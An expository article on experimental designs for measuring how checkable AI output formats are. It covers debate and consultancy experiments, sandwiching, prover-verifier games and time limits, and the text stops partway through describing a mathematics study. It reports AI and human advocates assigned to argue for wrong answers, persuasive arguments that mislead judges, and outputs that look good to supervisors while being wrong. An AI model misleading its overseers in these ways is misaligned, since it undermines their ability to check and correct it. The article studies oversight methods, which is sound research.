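# How to measure how checkable an AI output format is: experimental designs and their pitfalls

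## What the experiment measures and what it needs

An AI system can present the same answer as a bare verdict, a chain of reasoning steps, a diagram, or the transcript of a debate, or with quotations from a source. The output format is the way the answer and its support appear to the judge, who decides whether the answer is correct. The judge is usually a person, but in some studies it is another AI model. Checkability is how well a format lets a given judge accept correct answers and reject wrong ones in a given amount of time.

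Much of the interest in checkability comes from research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*). A supervisor who could not have produced an answer may still be able to check it, and whether they can do so can depend on the answer's format.

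An output's format is separate from the computation behind it. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) distinguishes the reasoning trace, the text a model generates before its final answer, from the form in which users see that text. It leaves aside whether the text faithfully records how the model reached its answer. Checkability experiments generally do the same, since a judge can use an argument to reach the right verdict even if the model reached its answer another way.

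Checkability also depends on who is judging. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one language model questioned another and then accepted or rejected its answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many disciplines, the accuracy gap between accepted and rejected answers collapsed. The paper attributes this to the judging model not knowing enough to tell a good argument from a flawed one. A result about a format may therefore not hold for other judges or other questions.

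### Why a popular format may not help

Asking people which format they find clearest would be much cheaper than testing how well they find errors, but the two methods gave conflicting results when Lim and colleagues used both. They had one model answer arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six, and planted a single error in some of the traces. Fifty participants looked for errors and then named the format they preferred.

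The most popular format, with 26% of the votes, was Plan-and-Solve, in which the model writes out a plan and then carries it out. With it, participants located 57.1% of the planted errors and reported an error in 19.2% of the correct traces (a false alarm). Plain step-by-step reasoning took 22% of the votes, but participants located 95.5% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on only 7.7% of correct traces. Participants most often chose Least-to-Most, which splits a problem into ordered subproblems, as the format that made errors easiest to locate. They located 90.5% of the errors with it, but it also had the highest false alarm rate, at 20.8%. These figures need some caution because each participant judged each format only once in this task. Every rate is based on fewer than fifty judgements, and the differences in false alarm rates reflect only a handful of them.

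Ratings can also fail to show that readers are detecting fewer errors. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) varied the tone of reasoning chains while keeping their errors the same. Participants noticed fewer errors when the tone was confident, but their agreement with the reasoning and their stated trust in it barely changed. This is plausible because a reader who overlooks an error has no reason to rate the text lower for it.

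A format may also earn worse ratings because it exposes errors. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) compared chatbot statements accompanied by citations, by code, or by no explanation. Citations led participants to rate incorrect statements as less accurate, as a checkable format should. But the same participants gave the system a mean reliability rating of 0.77, compared with 1.80 in the group that saw code. A designer choosing by reliability ratings would have picked code, even though the study suggests that errors stood out more with citations.

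### The parts of the experiment

An experiment on checkability has to record what judges decide and compare it with the truth. That takes five things:

- Questions with known answers. Without an answer key nobody can say which verdicts were right, which is why so many studies use exam questions, mathematics problems or reading comprehension.
- Correct outputs and wrong outputs. If every output were correct, a judge who accepted everything would look perfect.
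- At least two formats, applied to the same or comparable questions. One of them is often an answer-only condition, in which the judge sees the question and the answer without supporting material.
- Judges who are weaker than the system on these questions. Judges who can work out the answers themselves have little need of the format.
- A recorded verdict on each output, usually accept or reject, and preferably the time the judge took.

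*Reasoning Consensus* (2026) shows how small such an experiment can be. Eighteen graduate students judged material drawn from 18 questions. The majority answer from a set of AI attempts was correct on nine questions and wrong on the other nine. The study presented the reasoning as a graph, a vote or a debate. Each student saw six questions, two per format, one with a correct majority answer and one with a wrong one. Every question appeared in each format exactly twice, for a total of 108 trials. On comprehension questions, such as which main point most of the attempts relied on, students scored 82% with the graph, 82% with the vote and 79% with the debate. Such scores measure whether readers followed the reasoning. But readers can follow a wrong argument and believe it, so measuring checkability requires asking them to judge whether the answer is correct.

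The requirement that judges be weaker is easy to underrate. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had 19 undergraduates who had passed a placement test judge answers to competition-level mathematics problems, some with the model's justification and some without. The students were right 83.6% of the time from the answer alone and 80.9% of the time with the justification. Zhu and colleagues conclude that justifications help most when they supply information the judge would otherwise lack, and these students already had most of the information they needed.

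### Completeness, soundness and the two error rates

A judge can err by rejecting a correct output or by accepting a wrong one. In computer science, an interactive proof has a powerful but untrusted prover try to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. The proof system is complete if the verifier accepts true claims from an honest prover, and sound if no prover can get the verifier to accept a false claim.

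Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, carried these ideas over to language models. They trained a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a smaller model could check, and then tested the solutions on people working against a clock. Their definition of completeness asks for two things at once: the helpful prover must produce correct solutions, and the verifier must accept them. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object that a model may answer some questions wrongly and still give checkable arguments for the ones it gets right. They separate the two requirements. Write x for a question, π(x) for the prover's output, and v = 1 when the verifier accepts. Their conditions are then:

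- Completeness: if π(x) is correct, then v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every possible output z′ that is incorrect, v(x, z′) = 0.

Kim and Lee's version is better for comparing formats because it separates the quality of the answers from the ease of checking them.

No human or model judge meets either condition perfectly, so experiments measure how far judges fall short. The false rejection rate, the share of correct answers that judges reject, measures failures of completeness. The false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that judges accept, measures failures of soundness. But soundness covers every wrong output that anyone could construct, and an experiment shows judges only a sample. Kirchner and colleagues therefore limit their claim to wrong solutions produced by the same family of models with a limited amount of optimisation. A judge who accepts 5% of clumsy mistakes may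 accept a far larger share of wrong answers designed to persuade.

Lowering one error rate often raises the other. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, extend the theory to a human verifier who makes mistakes, and one of their examples is an organiser checking a conference schedule for conflicts. Suppose the schedule breaks one of its ten requirements, and the organiser checks one requirement at random, rejecting the schedule if the check fails. A careful organiser will pass the bad schedule with probability 0.9. Twenty independent checks reduce this to 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. Now suppose the organiser misreads a sound entry as a conflict 2% of the time. A schedule with no conflicts passes all twenty checks with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, so the same procedure that catches most bad schedules also rejects about a third of good ones. Zhang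 and colleagues therefore set a separate limit on each kind of error.

As an example of how to read the rates from data, suppose a judge sees 100 correct and 100 wrong answers in some format, rejects 10 of the correct ones and accepts 30 of the wrong ones.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The false rejection rate is 10/100, or 10%. The false acceptance rate is 30/100, or 30%. Overall accuracy is the number of right verdicts divided by the number of answers, (90 + 70)/200, or 80%. A second format under which the judge rejected 30 correct answers and accepted 10 wrong ones would also score 80%, but it would be much safer wherever accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a correct one.

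Accuracy depends as well on the share of wrong answers in the set. If that share is p, then

accuracy = (1 − p) × (1 − false rejection rate) + p × (1 − false acceptance rate).

Zhu and colleagues describe the extreme case, a judge who accepts every answer without reading it. If the model is right on 90% of questions, this judge is 90% accurate but has a false acceptance rate of 100%.

A milder effect appears in real data. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 AI models to judge the same answers to questions about images with and without an explanation. Adding a plain explanation raised the average false acceptance rate from 57.6% to 70.3% but lowered the false rejection rate from 23.3% to 12.6%. These changes nearly cancelled, so average accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Someone looking only at accuracy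 would have concluded that the explanations made almost no difference. The effects may differ in size when the judges are people, but opposite changes in the two error rates could still offset each other. Separating a judge's skill from a general readiness to accept requires two further measures, sensitivity and criterion.

Two formats recur in this research. In debate, two advocates, usually AI models, argue for opposing answers to a question, and the judge reads the transcript and picks one of the answers. In consultancy, a single advocate argues for one assigned answer, and the judge may question the advocate before deciding. In most experiments, the assigned answer is correct half the time, so a judge who always agrees does no better than chance.

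*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) credits an early formulation of debate to Geoffrey Irving and colleagues in 2018. Consultancy came later, as a baseline. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) ran every consultancy question twice, once with the consultant assigned the correct answer and once with the wrong one. The wrong-answer runs directly measure how often the judge sides with the consultant (false acceptance), and the correct-answer runs measure how often the judge turns the consultant down (false rejection). Debate between one correct and one wrong answer can't separate these errors, because a mistaken judge makes both in a single choice. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, therefore compared the two formats on accuracy, averaging consultancy over both assignments.

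### Sandwiching, and the gap it stands in for

All of this requires someone to know the right answers, but the most concerning situation is when nobody does. Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to study that situation in a 2021 essay, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers choose a task on which a model's ability is "sandwiched" between that of a less capable group of people and a more capable one. They look for methods that help the less capable group match the judgements of the more capable one. In one of Cotra's examples, people who know very little about economics or physics have to get a model to answer questions as well as it would under expert supervision. In another, people fluent in only one of two languages oversee a translation model.

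The experts must not take part until the end. Bowman and colleagues, who ran the first experiment based closely on the proposal, say the experts' role is only to evaluate, and replaced them with an answer key. Their participants could chat freely with a language model while answering multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, participants alone averaged 57.2% and the model's best score was 65.6%. Participants using the model reached 75.4%, still well below the 90% that published estimates give for experts. On reading comprehension questions about stories that participants had too little time to read in full, participants alone averaged 48.6%, the model's best score was 66.9%, participants using the model reached 76.8%, and the estimate for experts was 93.5%.

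The experiment was small, with four participants on each task, and it did not compare formats. It showed that suitable tasks exist, but also that a task's suitability can depend on who takes part. Each group originally had a fifth member who outperformed the model without help, scoring 84% in one group and 89% in the other. Bowman and colleagues excluded both because the experiment required judges weaker than the model. They acknowledge that this made it harder to observe cases in which the model's assistance fails to help.

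The main difficulty with sandwiching is that researchers create the gap between judge and system artificially, by hiding a text from the judge, limiting the judge's time, or recruiting people who do not know the subject. This gap stands in for a future one in which a system may reason in ways that no available person can follow. Khan and colleagues, whose judges could not see the story under discussion, note that access to information is only one of the ways future models may be stronger than their supervisors.

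In an appendix to *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra assumes that methods that work in sandwiching experiments have a good chance of still working once models surpass the best humans. One reader replied that people have faced similar problems for centuries without solving them well. For example, a business owner working with a lawyer will usually end up with a worse contract if the owner knows no law. The reader expected the typical failure to be output that looks good to its human supervisors but isn't. Experimenters can detect that failure with an answer key, which may not exist outside the experiment.

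However, Cotra's assumption depends on the same methods working in several domains and for people at several levels of ability, which researchers can test now. If one format works better than another for novices with plenty of time but worse for experts in a hurry, researchers have little basis for predicting which would help people check a system more capable than either group.

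## Hiding the source from the judge: the debate experiments

Experimenters can make a judge weaker than the system being checked by letting only the system read the text that contains the answer, which is called information asymmetry. This works even if the judge is cleverer than the system, because anyone who has read a story knows more about it than someone who hasn't. People can therefore stand in for the system, as they did in three of the four experiments described here.

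The four experiments used the same collection of questions, but their results seem to conflict. Two studies from 2022 found that reading arguments for both answers did not help judges. Two others, from 2023 and 2024, found that judges did better with debate. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the judges could see and what the researchers compared debate with.

### Stories, hard questions and verified quotations

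*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) is a collection of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. Hired writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, read each text in full and wrote questions with four possible answers. To test each question, five readers had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more to answer. Three to five others read the whole text with no time limit.

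About half of the questions in the collection count as hard, meaning that most of the timed readers got them wrong. The hard questions are still answerable, since the majority vote of new readers with no time limit was right on 89.1% of them.

Debate experiments use hard questions because a single quotation could settle an easy one. But a single quotation may also settle a question that is hard for someone in a hurry. In about 19% of their ratings of hard questions, untimed readers said that a sentence or two of context was enough, so Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) left out questions marked this way in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*.

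Fiction keeps judges from answering out of general knowledge. Michael et al. and Khan et al. used only science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright books. In 91% of the debates that Michael et al. ran, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so whatever accuracy judges reached after that must have come almost entirely from the debate.

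A debate in Michael and colleagues' experiment went as follows:

1. The judge read the question and two answers, without the story. One answer was correct. The other was the wrong option that the untimed readers had most often picked as the best distractor.
2. The judge stated how likely each answer was.
3. Two debaters who had read the story wrote opening statements at the same time, each defending one answer. A statement could be up to 750 characters long, of which up to 250 could be quotations from the story.
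4. The judge commented or asked questions, and the debaters replied in turn.
5. The judge either paid a small penalty for another round or stopped and gave a final probability for each answer.

The software highlighted quotations so that the judge knew they were word for word from the story. These were the judge's only hard evidence, since a debater could have made up everything else. Khan and colleagues, whose debaters were AI models, used a program that checked each quotation for an exact match in the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. It marked each one as verified or unverified, and the researchers told judges to trust only the verified ones. They point out that without such a tool, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different plot and the judge couldn't find out.

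### When judges could read the passage

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), the earliest of the four experiments, let judges see the text but gave them too little time to read it. The researchers hired 14 experienced writers, who read each passage and argued for an assigned answer in at most 500 characters, supported by one to three short snippets from the text. The writers earned a bonus each time a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong.

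The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They had 90 seconds per question. In the first condition, they saw only the full passage. The second condition added the snippets for both answers, and judges could click on a snippet to find it in the passage. The third also added the arguments. Judges rotated through the conditions and never saw the same question twice.

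Parrish and colleagues report accuracy separately for three groups of questions, based on how the researchers chose the wrong answer. In the largest group, which held about half of the questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the passage alone, 73.3% with snippets, and 71.7% with snippets and arguments. Judges also did best with snippets alone in the other two groups.

One possible explanation is that judges paid little attention to the arguments. The median judge took 57 seconds with arguments and 54 seconds without them, so judges must have taken most of the time they spent reading arguments from the time for the snippets and the passage. In a follow-up survey, 21 of 91 workers said they decided to ignore the arguments, some after being misled. But workers who said they read the arguments were no more accurate than those who ignored them, so inattention can't be the whole explanation.

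Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because neither writer had responded to the other. A second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), tested this by having new writers attack the existing arguments. The researchers tried out 32 freelance judges, kept the 16 who performed best, and allowed five minutes per judgement. All the judges had the passage and the snippets, and the conditions differed only in whether they also had the arguments.

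The judges could abstain. When they had only a mild incentive to do so, they were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.8% with them. Adding the counterarguments barely changed these figures, to 74.8% and 72.2%. Judges were wrong slightly more often with arguments, on 20.4% of questions compared with 17.1%. When the researchers made abstaining more attractive, judges were wrong about 13% of the time with or without arguments. None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant.

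The choice of judges is a more plausible explanation than poor counterarguments. Parrish and colleagues selected the 16 judges for how well they performed after seeing the passage, which probably favoured people who are good at finding answers in a text and so need someone else's argument less. Poor counterarguments are an unlikely explanation because raters who had read the passages found that 90% of the counterarguments for correct answers, and 85% of those for wrong ones, clearly responded to the other side.

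One question from this experiment shows why it matters whether the judge can see the passage. It asks about the main concern of an alien ship. The correct answer is that the ship wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same lines, in which the ship begs a passenger not to hurt himself because its masters would be displeased. The writer defending the correct answer added that the story never mentions bounty hunters, which a judge can't check without the passage.

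A judge with the passage can check this by searching for the phrase, but a judge without it can't, because no quotation proves that something is missing from a story. In a debate, the judge can still notice that the other side never quotes a line about bounty hunters, even though one would help its case. A judge who hears from only one advocate doesn't get this clue.

### When judges could not read the passage

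Michael and colleagues hid the passage from judges and compared debate with consultancy, which has only one advocate. They recruited 19 people at New York University, including 12 undergraduates from its debating team. All 19 served as both debaters and judges. The consultant could write and quote twice as much per round as each debater, so judges had the same maximum amount to read in both formats. In a separate part of the experiment, GPT-4 replaced the human advocates.

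| Advocates | Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Debate | 154 | 84% |
| Human | Consultancy | 96 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% |

With human advocates, debate's ten-point advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues estimate that a judge could have scored at most about 92.5%, because some of the official answers were open to dispute.

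Consultancy did worse even though judges saw more of the story. Consultants quoted an average of 402 characters of new text per round, compared with 362 from the two debaters combined. By the end, judges had seen 5.8% of the story in consultancies and 3.5% in debates. But a dishonest consultant could choose which lines to quote, and human consultants defending wrong answers deceived their judges 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant, whereas in a debate the opponent has a reason to quote it.

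With GPT-4 as the advocate, debate and consultancy scored about the same. GPT-4 was poor at finding evidence. In debates, it quoted only 127 characters of new text per round, and 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations. It was also unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when the AI consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the correct one. GPT-4's weakness therefore made consultancy look safer than it would be with a more capable advocate.

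The order of data collection complicates the comparison between human debate and human consultancy. Debates began in February 2023, but the researchers only developed the consultancy condition in June, and the group of participants changed over those months. When regular feedback sessions started, participants already had plenty of experience with human debates but were still learning to handle consultancies, which may have lowered their accuracy in consultancy.

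To check whether differences between judges explained the result, Michael and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed for each judge's skill. The advantage of debate remained statistically significant, but only barely (p = 0.0487). The model accounts for who judged in each format but not for how much practice they had with that format.

Khan and colleagues avoided several of these problems. All of their advocates were AI models, most of them GPT-4-Turbo. For each turn, the model wrote 16 versions, and the debate used the one that another model rated most persuasive. Every debate and consultancy had three rounds and a 900-word limit for the whole transcript. The researchers trained 30 judges and kept 21 based on how well they agreed with one another and how good their written explanations were, so the selection did not depend on the answer key. The judges received no feedback after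 training.

Across 953 judgements on 47 test questions, judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. Judges without a transcript were right 60% of the time, but this was in a later experiment on 24 different questions. The 28-point gain over no transcript is therefore a less careful comparison than the ten-point gain over consultancy. Still, accuracy with debate stayed between 86% and 92% on every set of questions that Khan and colleagues tried with GPT-4 debaters, so differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain a 28-point gap.

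### Why the four results differ

| | Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the passage | Full passage for 90 seconds | Full passage, 5 minutes per judgement | Quotations only | Quotations only |
| Interaction | One argument per side, no questions from the judge | Argument and counterargument per side, no questions from the judge | As many rounds as the judge wants, with questions | Three rounds, with and without questions |
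| Advocates | Experienced writers | Experienced writers | Mostly experienced debaters; GPT-4 in a separate part | GPT-4-Turbo, using the most persuasive of 16 attempts |
| Selection of judges | 194 crowdworkers who passed a reading test | The best 16 of 32 freelancers | 19 participants who also debated | 21 of 30, selected without the answer key |
| Feedback | After each answer | After each question | After each session, plus group reviews | None after training |
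| Comparison condition | Passage with snippets; passage alone | Passage with snippets | Consultancy | Consultancy; no help |
| Accuracy with arguments or debate | 71.7% | 72.8% | 84% (human), 78% (AI) | 88% |
| Accuracy in the comparison condition | 73.3% with snippets; 68.0% with passage alone | 74.8% | 74% (human), 80% (AI) | 78% with consultancy; 60% with no help |

(The one-turn figures are for the largest group of questions. The two-turn figures are for the first round of arguments, with the mild incentive to abstain.)

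Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why they found a benefit when Parrish and colleagues did not. Their debates could always continue for another round, so debaters had to expect that an opponent would expose a lie. Their judges could ask questions. Their judges also had to rely on the debate, whereas a judge who can skim the passage may learn more from it than from the arguments.

Khan and colleagues' results count against the first two reasons. Their human judges reached 88% accuracy in debates fixed at three rounds, and those who could ask questions did no better than those who only read a finished transcript. AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. The hidden passage is therefore the most plausible of the three reasons.

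The studies also used different comparison conditions. In the Parrish experiments, judges in both the snippet condition and the argument condition saw quotations chosen by both sides, so the experiments tested whether arguments add anything to those quotations. Michael et al. and Khan et al. compared two advocates with one, so judges in a debate had the opponent's quotations as well as the arguments. Both sets of results could be correct if quotations from two opposed readers help a great deal and the arguments around them add little.

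The direct test would hide the passage, show one group of people the quotations from both sides, and show another group the same quotations with the arguments. None of the four studies did this with human judges, but Khan and colleagues ran a version with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The model was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. They conclude that argument in ordinary language helps the side defending the wrong answer. They kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find quotations with arguments more natural to read and the combination is closer to how people use language models.

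People may need more explanation than a model does to make sense of a few lines from an unfamiliar story. But of the 16 human judges who answered Khan and colleagues' questionnaire, 81% said they too relied mostly on the quotations. If the result with GPT-4-Turbo holds for people, much of the benefit that these studies attribute to debate comes from letting two opposed readers choose the evidence. A designer might then get that benefit from a short list of quotations for each answer.

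### Is finding a quotation like checking an argument?

A more general objection is that hiding a text turns oversight into a lookup problem. The answer is in the story, and the honest advocate's main job is to find the lines that prove it. A judge who sees those lines usually needs only ordinary reading ability. Consistent with this, Khan and colleagues found that in 67% of the debates their judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations.

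Quotations can't narrow a gap in reasoning ability. Suppose a system writes a long mathematical proof and the judge can see every line but can't tell whether one of the steps is valid. The system has nothing further to quote. In the story experiments, each quotation narrows the gap because it shows the judge more of the story. Michael and colleagues note that if debates could go on forever, the debaters could reveal the entire story and the judge would know as much as they did. This is partly why the researchers penalized judges for extra rounds.

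*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also distinguishes recovering hidden source material from checking an answer already in view. Some evidence suggests that debate has more trouble with the second task. Michael and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, in which people debated counterintuitive physics questions. Some debaters defended wrong answers with long arguments made of many small steps. Both sides knew the conclusion was false, but neither could confidently say which step was mistaken. Michael and colleagues did not find this to be a significant problem in their own debates, but their debaters could use quotations to settle disputes, and the physics debaters could not.

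Khan and colleagues also tested debate without hiding anything from the judge. They first used the same model as debater and judge on ten sets of questions, and debate beat the best of several simpler methods on only one. They then gave the arguments of two GPT-4 debaters to a weaker model, Claude 2, which did no better on MMLU exam questions, among other tasks, than when it answered alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, reports the same pattern in a broader 2024 study with model judges. In that study, when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate was not significantly better than asking the weak judge directly.

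These results are hard to interpret because a weak model may also be bad at following a debate. Khan and colleagues suspected that this held Claude 2 back, and the Google DeepMind paper warns that a less capable judge may reason about the arguments too poorly to give a useful signal. A judge who can see everything may also ignore the debate and trust its own opinion. The failures therefore show that debate often stops helping when no text is hidden from the judge, but they don't establish that debate can't make up for a gap in reasoning ability.

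Later work suggests that it sometimes can, at least when the judge is a model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Debate helped when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, but not when they had no such advantage. If so, an experimenter who uses a capability gap should first measure whether the debaters know more about the answers than the judge does.

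Michael and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the text addresses only a limited kind of expertise gap, and that it isn't clear how their results would carry over to differences in reasoning or persuasion. They defend the design as similar to judging a debate between systems that know far more than the judge. Their judges reached 84% accuracy after seeing only 3.5% of the story, which is encouraging for questions that draw on more material than anyone has time to read. But the researchers also point out that some knowledge, such as an expert's intuition or a pattern learned from a very large number of examples, may not come down to a few quotable facts.

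Khan and colleagues expect useful debates to rest on whatever counts as evidence in each field, such as simulations in mathematics or experimental data in physics. This would extend the method well beyond stories, but they acknowledge that it would still leave out things that a model knows from its training but that no tool can easily cite or verify.

They also had a practical reason for choosing QuALITY. When a model has to defend a wrong answer to a factual or mathematical question, it often concedes. The judge can then easily pick the right answer, which makes debate look more effective than it is. A long story contains enough ambiguous lines to make a wrong answer seem plausible, so the debater keeps arguing. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues used the same stories for debates between models in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025). They say that hiding the source forces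 the judge to rely on the arguments rather than on background knowledge.

Experiments that use fiction can't show whether debate works on people who are already convinced of the wrong answer, because judges have no strong opinions about the plot of a story they have never read. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) kept the advocates' advantage but replaced the stories with claims about the real world. Two GPT-4o debaters cited sources that the researchers had given them, and before and after the debate, judges recorded whether they thought the claim was true. This design can measure how often debate corrects a mistaken belief and how often it overturns a correct one.

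### Human studies without a hidden text

At least two recent studies have tested people without hiding a source from them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two experiments with questions from several fields. Judges saw opposing arguments in one experiment and had a model guide their research in the other. Neither kind of help gave an overall advantage over open consultancy, in which people could consult a capable model that had not been told to defend a wrong answer.

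This is consistent with the studies that found debate better than consultancy, because the consultants in those studies defended the wrong answer half the time. An open consultant that is usually right is much harder to beat. According to the paper, no known published test had shown any oversight method outperforming an open consultant with human judges and a modern frontier model.

Carro and colleagues relied on the gap in knowledge between a strong model and non-experts. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 was the advocate and argued in three turns of up to 100 words each. In the basic version, each participant chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. The study had 507 participants across all versions.

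Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, a statistically significant gain, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. This is stronger evidence that debate improved on people's initial beliefs than that it beat consultancy. The debate group started about ten points lower, below chance, so it had more room to improve. After the sessions, the two groups were about nine points apart. Judging from the percentages, one group had roughly 90 judges and the other 80, and a nine-point difference between groups of that size could easily arise by chance.

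Judges in this study were also much less accurate than those in Michael et al. (84%) and Khan et al. (88%). This may be partly because they had no verified quotations to rely on, but the questions, judges and debate lengths also differed.

Carro and colleagues' experiment may also be closer to the story experiments than it first appears. Their judges could see everything the debaters wrote but lacked facts that the debaters knew. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information. They add that their questions were hard because the content was specialised and didn't require many steps of reasoning, which limits how far the results apply to the complex tasks where oversight matters most.

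## Setting a time limit

Experimenters can weaken a judge by hiding a text only when the answer depends on that text. In a school mathematics problem, the judge can see everything needed to check the solution, and most adults could check it with enough time. For this sort of task, experimenters often weaken the judge by setting a time limit. Kirchner and colleagues, for example, gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution.

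### What a deadline assumes

A deadline can stand in for a lack of ability only if a capable judge who is short of time makes roughly the same mistakes as a judge who has enough time but lacks the ability. This is plausible, because both will check only part of the work and rely on how convincing the rest looks. Lack of time is also a realistic problem for oversight, since AI systems produce text much faster than people can read it. Deadlines are also easy to adjust. An experimenter can give the same kind of judge more time and see what changes, but can't quickly give a novice an expert's knowledge.

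*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) offers some indirect support. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. Half of the images came with a time limit. Time pressure raised the experts' average reliance on the AI from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 means adopting its estimate completely. Experts with less professional experience also relied on it more, although this doesn't show that time pressure and inexperience led to the same mistakes.

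The main objection to using a time limit to stand in for a lack of expertise is that a hurried judge often fails by never reaching the faulty step, whereas a judge who is out of their depth can read that step several times and still think it is right. More time would help only the hurried judge, and the same might be true of a format that puts the most doubtful step first. A hurried judge also usually knows that they haven't finished, so they have a reason for caution that someone who has misunderstood the whole argument may lack.

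A direct test would give the same outputs to hurried experts and unhurried novices, then compare which errors each group missed and which format each group did best with. None of the time-pressure studies described below did this. Until a study does, it is safest to apply results obtained under a deadline only to people who are short of time.

### Deadlines, free time and charges

People can usually decide faster if they accept more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. A judge's accuracy typically starts near chance, rises as they read and check, and then levels off, following a different curve for each format. Suppose judges are right 80% of the time after 30 seconds with quotations, and 85% of the time after 70 seconds with a chain of reasoning. The reasoning may be easier to check, or the judges may have done better only because they spent longer on it.

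A fixed deadline removes this ambiguity by giving every judge the same maximum time, but it can hide the value of a slower process. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), an AI model had 2.1 seconds to answer. Answers that followed more than 400 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning had an average gain of 0.526, compared with 0.049 for answers without reasoning. None of the answers with long reasoning arrived on time, while 96.7% of those without reasoning did. Token limits can cause the same problem for model judges. In one setting of *SLMJury* (2026), the judge had ten tokens to give a verdict, and models that always reason before answering used all ten on reasoning and never gave one.

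The experimenter can instead let judges take as long as they like and record how long they spend on each format. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checking AI answers against a full document took longer than people who had retrieved passages or an AI explanation. But a format can also be quick because it discourages checking. Participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) spent about four seconds on their second decision, after seeing the AI's advice. They spent about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't.

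More time does not always reduce both error rates. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that people who took longer were better at resisting wrong advice but also rejected more correct advice. This is a correlation, and people may take longer when they doubt the advice.

Recorded times also depend on when the clock starts. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) showed explanations word by word and started timing once the whole explanation was on the screen. Participants could read while the words were appearing, so the recorded time leaves out much of the time they spent on the explanation. Experiments that compare formats of different lengths should start timing when the first word appears.

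A third option is to penalize judges for continuing, as Michael and colleagues did for extra rounds of debate. In *Algorithm Reliance*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026) used a queue to give participants a reason to work quickly. Participants recommended jokes to simulated customers, who kept arriving during five-minute rounds. Heavier loads made participants more willing to use an algorithm's advice. A penalty lets judges spend their time where they think it will help, as a supervisor would at work, but the result then depends on the size of the penalty and on how well judges can tell which answers need a closer look.

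### The 45-second study

Kirchner et al. compared solutions to school mathematics problems that a language model wrote at different stages of training. Some came from the starting model, and others from a version trained only to get the right answer, sampled after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps. The rest came from successive rounds of checkability training, in which the model learned to write correct solutions that a much smaller model would accept. All were step-by-step solutions, so the study compared ways of writing in one format.

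The main human study worked as follows:

- For each problem and each stage of training, the researchers collected up to one correct and one wrong solution. They excluded problems that yielded only correct or only wrong ones.
- They assigned solutions at random to 75 paid contractors, making sure that each person saw a balance of correct and wrong solutions from each stage.
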